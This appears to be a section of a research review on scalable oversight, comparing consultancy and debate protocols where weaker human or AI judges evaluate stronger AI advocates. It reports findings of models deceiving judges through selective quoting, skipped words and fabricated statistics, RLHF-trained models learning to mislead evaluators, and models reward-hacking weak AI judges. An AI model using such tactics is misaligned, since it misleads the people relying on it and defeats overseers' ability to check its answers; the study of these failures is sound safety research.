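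| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.25% → 48.75% | 41.3% → 57.6% | — |
| Jones and colleagues, pooled conversations | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | — | — | 71% |

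## AI judges, and what happens as the advocate grows more persuasive

Developers often let one language model grade another's answers because human judges are slow and expensive. In consultancy, AI judges have so far done worse than people when they cannot read the source. AI judges tend to agree with whoever is addressing them, so a consultant can persuade them without offering better evidence.

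### Judges that agree too readily

Khan and colleagues also ran their consultancies with AI judges. GPT-4-Turbo judged a consultant that was another copy of GPT-4-Turbo and used best-of-16 selection as before. When the AI judge saw only the question and the two answers, it chose correctly 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Hearing a consultant raised this to 54%, and reading a debate raised it to 76%. When the judge could read the story, it reached 92.5%. Consultancy therefore closed about 13% of the gap between guessing and reading the story, and debate closed about 63%. Human judges were right in 78% of consultancies of the same kind.

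This comparison used only 47 questions, so the consultant's six-point gain could be due to chance. The evidence for debate's lead is stronger, because the lead held for every judge model on a separate set of 400 questions. In that larger test, using a stronger judge model clearly improved accuracy in debates but made little difference in consultancies.

A clue to the poor result comes from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They point out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Let r be the share of right-side consultants whom the judge accepts, and d the deception rate. When half the consultants argue for each side,

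$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{r+(1-d)}{2},\qquad \text{win rate}=\frac{r+d}{2}$$

where the win rate is the share of all sessions in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer. An accuracy of 54% and a win rate of 90% imply that r is 94% and d is 86%. The AI judge thus accepted nearly everything, true or false. The corresponding deception rate for human judges was about 32%.

Judging the same transcript repeatedly does not help a judge that tends to side with the consultant. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. This raised accuracy by four points in debates. In consultancies, accuracy fell by up to half a point, which is too small to count as a real decline. Voting cancels errors that vary between attempts, but this judge made the same error each time by siding with the consultant. Human judges' mistakes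 vary more from person to person, which may be why pooling their verdicts helped.

A supervisor also could not solve the problem by keeping only the AI judge's confident verdicts. The judge was overconfident under every protocol, especially in consultancies, where even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate. In some cases it reversed its decision when the researchers swapped the labels on the two answers, yet remained more than 98% confident. Longer conversations helped somewhat. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer became less persuasive over up to six rounds, perhaps because another AI's questions made the judge less inclined to agree.

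GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Newer judges may agree with the advocate less readily. One later test used a judge from 2025, but no story was hidden from that judge.

### Judges that already know most of the answers

That test is part of Carro and colleagues' experiment on little-known science and technology. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4 and the consultant was the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Sonnet 4 had probably learned many of the facts during its training, and it picked the right statement 84.4% of the time before the conversation. After hearing the consultant, its accuracy fell to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Accuracy fell by a similar amount with debate, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall narrowly missed statistical significance.

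Carro and colleagues also gave the judge an initial belief by writing a true or false general claim about the subject into the judge's instructions. They then asked about a more specific point.

| Belief given to the judge | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| False | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

The opposite movements under consultancy are to be expected, because a consultant who argues for each side half the time pulls any judge's accuracy towards 50%. A judge who is nearly always right has little to gain from a consultant arguing for the right answer and a lot to lose from one arguing for the wrong answer. The reverse is true for a judge who is nearly always wrong.

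Suppose the consultant wins over a share s of the judges who disagree with it and leaves the others as they were. A judge with starting accuracy a then ends at

$$a+\frac{s(1-2a)}{2}$$

The figures in the table fit this formula if the consultant won over about 40% of the judges who held the true belief when it argued for the false one, and about 26% of the judges who held the false belief when it argued for the true one. The model is crude, so the gap between 40% and 26% is weak evidence of a real difference, but nothing here suggests that the consultant was more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

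In debates, each judge moved further towards the belief it had started with. Perhaps this is because a debate always contains a case for what the judge already thinks, while half of all consultancies contain only the case against it. The instructions told the judge to answer from its assigned viewpoint but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so some of the movement in both results could reflect how Sonnet 4 weighed those two instructions.

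Sonnet 4 was the only AI judge that Carro and colleagues tested in consultancy. In debates without an assigned belief, results depended heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, three other proprietary models did not change significantly, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, which would explain why Khan and colleagues' judges gained so much more from it.

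### Generating many arguments and keeping the best

So far the consultant's skill has been fixed. Khan and colleagues also varied it, using best-of-N selection:

1. The consultant writes N versions of its argument for the side it must defend.
2. A scoring model, which cannot read the story either, predicts how persuasive the judge will find each version.
3. The judge sees only the version with the highest score.
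4. The judge or an interviewer responds, and the process starts again for the next round.

The consultant stays the same but gets more attempts, and someone with tastes like the judge's chooses among them. If one draft in twenty contains an unusually convincing misreading of the story, the chance that such a draft is available to choose is 5% with a single draft, 19% with four and 56% with sixteen. Milgrom's salesman, who shows the buyer only his most favourable data, gains from a large stock of data in the same way.

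As the number of drafts in best-of-N selection grew, consultants won more often and judges became less accurate. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more from selection than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues also tried having another model criticise each draft so that the consultant could revise it, but this improved persuasiveness less than best-of-N. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains levelled off after sixteen drafts. In debates, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate.

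Part of the decline in judge accuracy under consultancy follows arithmetically from the consultant's win rate. If a consultant wins 90% of its sessions and argues for the wrong answer in half of them, the judge must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. At a win rate of 100%, accuracy is exactly 50%. A consultant that becomes persuasive enough will therefore lower accuracy however it argues. Debate has no such ceiling, because one debater's win is always the other's loss.

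Khan and colleagues offer an explanation for which side improves first, which the arithmetic does not settle. Developers had already trained these models on human approval, which left them good at arguing for true answers and poor at arguing for false ones. When told to defend a wrong answer, the models often conceded the point. Selection discards the drafts that concede and can find deceptive approaches that the model would otherwise seldom use. Consultants arguing for the right answer were already doing well, so they had less to gain.

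This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by comparing models with and without approval training. If it is right, best-of-N should matter less for a model that already defends false answers fluently. GPT-5 may be one, since it never abandoned a false answer in Jones and colleagues' experiment. It would then deceive more judges without selection and gain less from selection. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues varied the number of drafts, so the best-of-N finding still comes only from 2023 models.

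### Training a consultant to win

Unlike selection, training changes how the model argues from then on. Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant to persuade a judge who could not read the story. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and first taught it to imitate earlier human and GPT-4 advocates. Then, at each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the session from each speech, recorded the judge's final confidence in the consultant's answer, and trained the model toward speeches that led to higher confidence.

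An unmodified GPT-4-Turbo judge was too agreeable, siding with the consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant's training began. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained the judge too, using the verdicts of human judges from the two earlier studies, which made it more accurate and better calibrated.

The consultant's win rate rose from 36% to about 50%, while judge accuracy showed no clear change and averaged 68%. Khan and colleagues instead found that accuracy fell, but deception can increase even when accuracy holds steady. If accuracy stayed at 68% throughout, the formulas for accuracy and win rate imply that the judge's acceptance of right answers rose from 54% to 68%, while the deception rate rose from 18% to 32%. Training would then have made the consultant about 14 percentage points more convincing for both right and wrong answers, leaving average accuracy unchanged despite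 the large increase in successful deception.

The trained consultant seems to have won with less evidence. It used 70% fewer quotes than before training, although this drop was barely statistically significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. Models trained for debate, by contrast, quoted 96% more words from the story. Judge accuracy in those debates rose by four points.

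Some of what the consultant learned probably worked only on the judge it trained with. Arnesen and colleagues showed speeches from different stages of training to GPT-4o, which had played no part in it. Win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for consultants. Much of the difference between consultancy and debate disappeared when the judge read one consultancy for each answer side by side, so hearing both cases may matter more than having an opponent who replies.

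### Training on approval

Consultants in these experiments argued for the side the researchers assigned them. Ordinary AI assistants choose their own answers, but developers train many of them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve a wrong answer because it sounds right, they reward the model for being convincing even though it was wrong.

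*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect with Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. The model answered questions about QuALITY passages and wrote an argument for each answer. Human evaluators saw the answer, the argument and the whole passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). They had only three minutes, but they were better placed than a judge in a consultancy because they could look up any quotation.

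Wen and colleagues ran the training with two reward models, one trained on judgements of answers to such questions and one on general user preferences. Neither improved the model's accuracy much. To measure how convincing its errors were, they looked at questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training. The share of these wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. After training with the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

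The model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF its inventions were more convincing, and in one case made-up statistics persuaded an evaluator that the answer must be right. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which caused trouble even for evaluators who checked. Its arguments also became more consistent, whereas before training it had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Wen and colleagues give examples of these changes but did not count them, so the results do not show how much of the increase came from selective evidence and how much from fabrication.

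In a second experiment, ten students had ten minutes to check each computer program and could run their own tests. The share of wrong programs they accepted still rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after training. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, and the students' own tests were similarly simple.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the code behind these results. The code never gave the reward models the passages during training, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good. It also cut the language model's passages to fewer than 500 tokens, and in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the researchers reran the training, the model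 chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the cuts alone do not explain the original result. ICLR Blogposts' rerun covered only the general reward model and had no human evaluators, so nobody knows how often the corrected model would mislead people.

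Wen and colleagues replied that many training systems shorten long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The second point partly applies here, because a judge in a consultancy cannot read the source either. But the consultant can read it, whereas this model mostly could not during training. The model therefore had little true evidence to select from, so the experiment shows more about bluffing than about omission.

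Two experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by using mathematics, where both models can see the whole question and the researchers know the right answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school-level word problems. The only reward was an AI judge's confidence that a solution was correct, and the judge had no answer key. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters under three judges of different sizes from the same family.

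| Judge's size (parameters) | Model's accuracy before and after training | Share of its answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

In one accepted solution, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41. Larger judges within a family limited the damage, but rewarding judge approval did not clearly improve accuracy in any of twelve combinations of model and judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about five points, so the judge had been limiting that model. The smaller model still made no clear gain. Although the experiment is recent, the models Wang trained date from 2024.

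At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of pressure on stronger models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 67%, and peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when training used an answer key. With further training, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With an even weaker judge, the model began exploiting the judge's errors sooner.

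A developer without an answer key could not have known when to stop training, because the reward kept improving after accuracy had begun to fall. Kenton and colleagues confirm on 2025 models that a single model can learn to exploit a weaker judge. But their judge could read the entire solution, so they did not test whether training teaches a model to withhold evidence.

### Turning the consultant's skill up and down

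In experiments with language models, it is hard to separate skill at choosing evidence from skill with words. In 2026, researchers avoided this problem with a new version of Irving and colleagues' pixel experiment, in which the consultant could not argue in words. They divided each image into 36 cells, and the consultant named what the image showed and revealed four cells to support its claim. The judge was a small image classifier trained on randomly chosen cells. A computer can try all 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36.

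The researchers controlled the consultant's skill by limiting how selectively it could choose which cells to reveal. For each possible label, such as "3" or "8", the consultant ranked all 58,905 combinations of cells by how confident they would make the judge in that label. It then averaged the judge's confidence over the top k combinations, claimed the label with the highest average, and revealed one of that label's top k combinations at random. When k was 1, it always revealed the most persuasive combination, and when k was 58,905, it chose among all of them at random. The consultant was free to claim the correct label if that label had the highest average.

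The researchers used three standard image collections, each in its original form and in a version without the simplest statistical differences between classes. In all six cases, the most selective consultant made more false claims than the one that chose blindly, and the share of correct claims fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. An opponent who chose two of the four cells largely prevented this decline.

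The judge's accuracy, by contrast, first rose as the consultant became more selective in five of the six cases, and fell only near the top of the range. A moderately selective consultant shows the judge informative parts of the image instead of empty corners, while only a very selective one finds the rare combinations that make the classifier detect something that isn't there. With the original MNIST digits, accuracy kept rising up to the most selective consultant. A more skilled consultant therefore does not always make judgements worse, and Kenton and colleagues' model likewise improved before it declined.

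The researchers then let the judge learn from cells that a consultant had chosen, with the correct labels as feedback. When this judge was also told the consultant's claim, it was right about 94% of the time on MNIST, compared with 61% for the original judge looking at random cells. No form of debate did meaningfully better. The judge had learned to accept most claims but to give lower scores to those that the revealed cells did not support well, so the consultant usually did best by naming the true digit.

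Such a judge needs many examples with known answers, which people lack when they most need a consultant. Images are also an easy case, because a few random cells usually favour the correct answer, while a few random lines from a novel rarely answer a question about it. The consultant could name the true digit only because it was free to choose its claim.

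## Does forcing the advocate to argue the wrong side exaggerate the problem?

Most experiments so far used assigned consultancy, in which the researchers made the consultant defend a wrong answer about half the time. In open consultancy, the model picks its own side. A capable model would usually pick the right one, so its judge would see far fewer false arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. Nobody has told that model which side to take, so ordinary use is closer to the open form. Assigned consultancy may therefore make a lone advocate look worse than it would be in practice.

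The objection is associated with the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, who urged researchers in *Open consultancy* (2024) to compare debate with open consultancy instead of assigned consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) later adopted that baseline. Roger's argument depends on how developers train the consultant, but the simpler version of the objection, that models are usually right, needs an answer first.

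### One judge, two kinds of consultant

Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If π is the share of consultants on the right side,

$$\text{accuracy}=0.9\,\pi+0.4\,(1-\pi)$$

| | Consultant right 50% of the time | Consultant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 65% | 85% |
| Accuracy from accepting every answer | 50% | 90% |
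| Deception rate | 60% | 60% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 40% | 7% |
| Share of rejected answers that are right | 20% | 69% |

The objection is correct about accuracy, since a user of the second consultant ends up with far fewer wrong answers than the 65% figure suggests. But accuracy rises by 20 points only because the consultant argues for the wrong answer less often. The judge is no better at spotting wrong answers and still accepts 60% of them.

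The judge also makes results worse in the second case. In every 100 sessions, it catches four wrong answers but rejects nine right ones, so the user would do better to accept every answer. This judge helps only if the consultant is right less than 80% of the time.

A judge who knew that the consultant was right 90% of the time should accept its answer even when the argument is unconvincing. The consultant is four times as likely to be unconvincing when arguing the wrong side as when arguing the right side, so an unconvincing argument cuts the odds that it is right from 9:1 to 9:4. The answer is still 69% likely to be correct. Always accepting the consultant's answer raises accuracy from 85% to 90%, but it also raises the deception rate from 60% to 100%. A judge in open consultancy can therefore be highly accurate without ever catching an error.

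A researcher who had worked on the assigned experiments made much the same point in a reply to *Open consultancy*. If a model is right 90% of the time, people can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising it. Starting from even odds makes it easier to see how much information a protocol gives the judge. The researcher added that the experimenters never meant 50/50 assignment as a practical way of getting answers. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy was useful for working out what makes debate succeed, but not as a standard for the best way to use an untrusted expert.

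Assigning the consultant the right and wrong answers equally often also fits the purpose of oversight, which is to catch a consultant that is mistaken or dishonest. A dishonest model could be right on the 90% of questions where it has no reason to lie, and you could not tell from its overall record how well the judge does on the other 10%.

The table assumes that the deception rate stays the same when the consultant chooses its side, but either of two differences could change it. A model ordered to defend a false answer may lie clumsily, as GPT-4 did in 2023, while a model that picks a wrong answer itself usually believes it. The question is also probably hard if the model picked the wrong answer itself.

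### Training the consultant to convince

Roger did not rely on the consultant's usual honesty. The proposal in *Open consultancy* is meant to work even with a model that would like to deceive:

1. The consultant picks an answer and writes a justification for it.
2. A weaker judge estimates how likely that answer is to be correct.
3. Developers train the consultant with this estimate as its reward.
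4. After training, they take whichever side the consultant picks as the final answer, without asking the judge.

For a given question, let $c_T$ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the best argument for it, and $c_F$ the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the best argument for that one. A consultant trained to maximise its reward argues for the truth whenever $c_T>c_F$, because lying would earn it less. The developers then rely on the consultant's knowledge of what convinces the judge, rather than on the judge's verdict on any single argument.

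Letting the consultant choose its side can even beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the judge rates the true argument 55% on average and the false one 50%, and each rating varies at random with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the higher-rated argument wins the debate, the true argument wins only about 57% of the time. A consultant that knows the averages always does better by arguing for the truth. The example follows one of Roger's, which assumes that hearing the two arguments together does not change how convincing either is. Roger called such assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

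Choosing a side also lets the consultant think before it commits. If the answer depends on a long calculation, an open consultant can do it and then defend the result. An assigned consultant that calculated honestly would undermine its own case half the time.

Akbir Khan, lead author on the best-of-16 experiments with QuALITY stories, disputed the premise that true arguments convince better. Khan said that one could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and that a non-expert who saw only one would accept it. In a debate, the judge's probabilities for the two sides must add up to 100%, but in consultancy $c_T$ and $c_F$ come from separate conversations, so both could be 90%. If $c_F$ is larger, a dishonest consultant that chooses its side will pick the false one every time, while a consultant assigned a side at random will argue it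 half the time.

Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate when the AIs are very capable, but thought only experiments could show when and on which tasks. The original post also conceded that the method fails if an AI can argue equally well for right and wrong answers, or can cause a catastrophe in a few actions before training corrects it.

Three of the 2026 experiments described earlier bear on the premise. In the two with mathematics, models chose their own answers and were rewarded when a judge approved, much as in Roger's first three steps, and their accuracy eventually fell when the judge was weak. In the pixel experiment, the most selective consultants made more false claims. Stronger judges helped, but the truth was not reliably the easiest thing to argue once a consultant could exploit the judge's weaknesses. Roger predicted with 70% confidence that trained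 open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. These experiments do not settle that prediction, because none of them trained a consultant on a story hidden from its judge.

### Nine sets of questions, with sides assigned and chosen

Google DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of consultancy without training, using 128 two-choice questions from each of nine collections.

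| Setting | Questions | What the judge lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, and hard science questions with an expert's explanation | The text |
| Everything visible | General academic knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the science questions without the explanation | Knowledge or skill |
| Images, also visible | College-level questions with pictures | Knowledge or skill |

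The consultant was Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. The judges were three weaker models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro) and another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only one that could judge the image questions. In assigned consultancy, the consultant argued once for each answer over three rounds. When the judge could not see the text, software checked the consultant's quotations.

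Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy in all three settings, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference for images was statistically significant. In the setting with hidden texts, every judge did best when it could read the text itself. When judges could see everything, debate gave the weaker ones little or no advantage over answering alone. Cutting the conversations from three rounds to one made no significant difference, so further questions to the consultant did not help these judges. Kenton and colleagues partly conceded the objection, writing that assigned consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

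For open consultancy, the researchers reused existing conversations. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and kept the consultancies in which its assigned side matched its own answer.

The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. If a judge accepts both kinds at the same rate w, its accuracy falls short of blind acceptance by

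$$(1-w)(2\pi-1)$$

Such a judge can at best match a consultant that is usually right, and it does so only by accepting everything.

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would choose and the other must oppose it. Judges in open debate accepted somewhat fewer of the model's right choices but rejected far more of its wrong ones. The paper shows these rates only in graphs. When judges could not see the source text, open consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy than open debate, because the model was usually right and judges mostly believed it. When judges could see the questions and images, accuracy was about equal.

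The first version of these results, which appeared on 5 July 2024, was wrong. Roger noticed that on visible questions the weaker judges did no better with an open consultant than on their own, even though they would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. The DeepMind researchers checked their code and found that they had selected sessions using the weak judge's direct answers instead of the consultant's. Correcting this raised the weaker judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly that of the strong model answering alone, and left the accuracy figures for debate unchanged. The corrected version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* appeared on 12 July.

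The exchange also showed that Roger and the DeepMind researchers wanted different things from open consultancy. Roger saw it as a way to find out what a model believes, which cannot reveal where those beliefs are wrong. The DeepMind researchers cared about the judge's verdict because it could serve as the training reward. If a judge approves the model's mistakes as readily as its correct answers, training on that approval may entrench the mistakes. The experiment did not test Roger's full method, because nobody trained the consultant to convince the judge. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note that "open consultancy" now refers to versions both with and without this training, and they used the version without it.

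The judges were 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its direct answers were right on three of the four questions, so judges who accepted them all would have scored 75%. On their own, the judges were right 55% of the time. Those who then questioned the AI freely reached 69%, significantly below 75% (p = 0.003).

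Other participants first read an argument for each answer. They scored 73%, which is not significantly different from 75%, and did better than the first group on questions the AI had got wrong. Across both groups, participants overcame a wrong AI answer in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the AI had switched to supporting the right answer, so participants did not catch all 72 errors on their own.

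### Measuring whether honesty pays

Accuracy cannot show whether a protocol would encourage a model to be honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a quick trial on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well on accuracy despite providing no oversight.

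They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which compares what the AI would earn by arguing for each answer:

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_T-\log p_F$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and $p_F$ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing an AI argue for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A positive value means the AI does better by arguing for the true answer, which is Roger's condition $c_T>c_F$. The calculation does not depend on how often the AI chooses each side. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes true and false answers equally.

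Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on the Brier score. Their formula simplifies to $2(p_T-p_F)$, which gives the last column of this table. Their experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and several stronger models as advocates.

| Protocol | ASD (Brier version) | Gap between $p_T$ and $p_F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no conversation | 1.23 | 61 points |
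| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28–0.37 | 14–18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37–1.42 | 68–71 points |

A conversation with a consultant almost eliminated the judge's ability to favour the truth, while a single argument did little harm. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed. They told consultants that neither their answer nor their arguments had to be correct, while models giving a single argument received the debaters' instructions, which told them to expect an opponent. The judge could see the whole problem, so the result may not apply when the judge cannot see the text.

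The Brier version is closer to the older measure than the paper suggests. When the consultant argues for each side half the time, the average probability the judge gives the true answer is

$$\frac{p_T+(1-p_F)}{2}=\frac12+\frac{\text{ASD}}{4}$$

Assigning the advocate the right and wrong sides equally often therefore already measures, on a different scale, whether honesty helps the advocate. This justifies the equal split better than any claim that real consultants are wrong half the time.

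The measures capture different things, as the judge from the earlier example shows. The ASD in the last row uses that judge's acceptance rates as probabilities.

| Measure | Question it answers | Judge who accepts 90% of right and 60% of wrong answers | Judge who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with sides assigned evenly | Can the judge tell right from wrong using the arguments alone? | 65% | 50% |
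| Accuracy when the consultant is right 90% of the time | How often will a user get the right answer? | 85% | 90% |
| The same accuracy minus that of blind acceptance | Does the judge's scrutiny help? | −5 points | 0 |
| Deception rate | How often does a wrong answer get through? | 60% | 100% |
| ASD (logarithmic version) | Does arguing for the truth earn more? | 0.41 | 0 |

Even when the average ASD favours the truth, lying can be more persuasive on some questions. Suppose that on eight questions out of ten, the judge assigns the true answer a 90% probability after hearing an argument for it, and the false answer 50% after hearing an argument for that. On the other two questions, the figures are 60% and 90%. The average gap favours the truth by 26 points. But a consultant trained to convince, and free to choose its side, would argue for the false answer on those two questions, and the judge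 would be 90% sure of it both times. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work look at the worst cases as well as the average, because a single harmful answer from a very capable AI could do serious damage.

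## How judges look for hidden evidence

A judge who cannot open the source can still question the consultant. A good question forces a consultant defending the wrong answer to either produce the damaging passage or visibly dodge. Michael and colleagues provide the fullest record of what judges ask, having met regularly with their participants to review sessions that had gone wrong. Judges told them that human consultancies felt considerably harder than debates because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying outright or hiding something.

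### The questions judges ask

A judge can ask the consultant for the strongest evidence for the other answer, but the participants concluded that this might not work. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can reply that the story contains no such evidence, and the judge should give that reply little weight, for the reasons given in the calculation about silence. If the judge wonders why anyone would offer an answer with no support at all, the consultant can seem helpful by offering weak evidence.

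Judges therefore tried other wordings. They asked for evidence that disproves the other answer, because "it's not in the story" doesn't satisfy that request. They also invented a version of the story in which the other answer is true and presented it to the consultant. Any consultant, honest or not, then has to search for passages that contradict this version, which gives a dishonest one more chances to say something the judge can catch.

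Judges can also choose which evidence to see, rather than leaving that choice to the consultant. Verified quotes in these experiments carried numbers showing where in the story they came from, so a judge could ask for the words on either side of a quote, or for a passage the consultant had not quoted, even one picked at random. Asking the consultant to explain such a passage could also force it to contradict itself.

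Judges could expose GPT-4 with less effort. Participants advised asking it to summarise the whole story or to argue for the other answer, because its replies often revealed evidence against the answer it was defending. In one session, GPT-4 had to argue that a man never left his building because he was locked in. The other answer was that he feared radiation, and GPT-4's summary described the building as cut off because of fears of radiation. The judge's confidence in GPT-4's answer fell to 1%, but returned to 50% after GPT-4 gave another speech, about a broken elevator.

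Judges also watched for false statements, and usually turned sharply against an advocate they caught in an obvious lie. But advocates for the right answer make false statements too. In one debate, the advocate for the right answer misremembered which planet some emeralds were on. The judge called this a lie, said it was reason enough to vote the other way, and got the question wrong. In another, the advocate for the right answer deliberately lied about who had shot a character, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the wrong answer. Watching for false statements also doesn't help against a consultant who only leaves things out.

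### A session in which questioning worked

Michael and colleagues published one consultancy as an example of successful probing, but noted that it was not typical. The story, "Muck Man", is about a convict named Asa who has his body altered so that he can work on another planet. The question was what main benefit people get from becoming "changelings", as those altered this way are called. The right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers.

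| Consultant's speech | What the judge learned from it | Judge's belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Only the question and the two answers | 55% |
| 1 | Asa wants revenge on a company; a fragment mentions the "advantages of changeling bodies" | 40% |
| 2 | The programme also shortens sentences, which the consultant calls a secondary benefit | 50% |
| 3 | Some changelings can glide, and others can jump like grasshoppers | 30% |
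| 4 | Asa is talking to a doctor "assigned to his case" | 45% |
| 5 | The law requires changelings to give informed consent | 25% |
| 6 | One year as a changeling replaces five years of a convict's sentence | 35% |
| 7 | High pay attracted few people, but the consultant has skipped some words | 60% |
| 8 | The skipped words | 90% |
| 9 | Nothing new | 90% |

The judge found the hidden evidence by repeatedly asking what came after the fragment in the first speech, which stopped at the end of a sentence. In the sixth speech the consultant supplied a later passage, about the law for convicts, but left a gap of about twenty words before it. The judge asked for those words by their position numbers. The consultant gave the beginning and end of the gap but left out the middle, and the judge noticed and demanded the complete text. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling".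 If few people wanted the change even for high pay, superhuman powers could hardly be its main attraction.

The seventh speech moved the judge's belief in the right direction, from 35% to 60%, before the missing words appeared. A consultant with nothing to hide had little reason to skip seven words from the middle of a short passage that the judge had asked for, so skipping them was itself evidence. The judge could see the gap only because the quotes were numbered. If the consultant had been free to paraphrase, nothing would have looked missing.

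Persisting also improved the judge's score, which ended at about −0.55. Stopping after the fifth speech, with 25% on the right answer, would have given −2.2. But a judge could easily have stopped there, since the first five speeches had left the judge more doubtful of the right answer than at the start.

### A session in which it failed

Another published consultancy used many of the same tactics and ended with the wrong answer. In "The Cool War", a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm, and the question was why. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, but the consultant had to argue that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans.

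The consultant had one excellent quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The evidence against the consultant's claim comes later, when Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans' room and leaves it in a stolen car. After their arrest, the Cubans complain that a fat little Russian has framed them.

After four speeches, the judge still gave each answer a 50% chance and asked what a dishonest advocate would use to support the other answer. The consultant seemed to cooperate by mentioning the arrest and quoting part of the sentence about it, but it stopped a few lines before the complaint about being framed. It also said the scapegoat theory was hard to argue for. The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer.

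The judge then asked for a summary and for the first and last 500 characters of the story. None of these contained the invoice trick or the complaint. Whenever the judge asked for Pashkov's own thoughts, the consultant repeated the quotation about the United States. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

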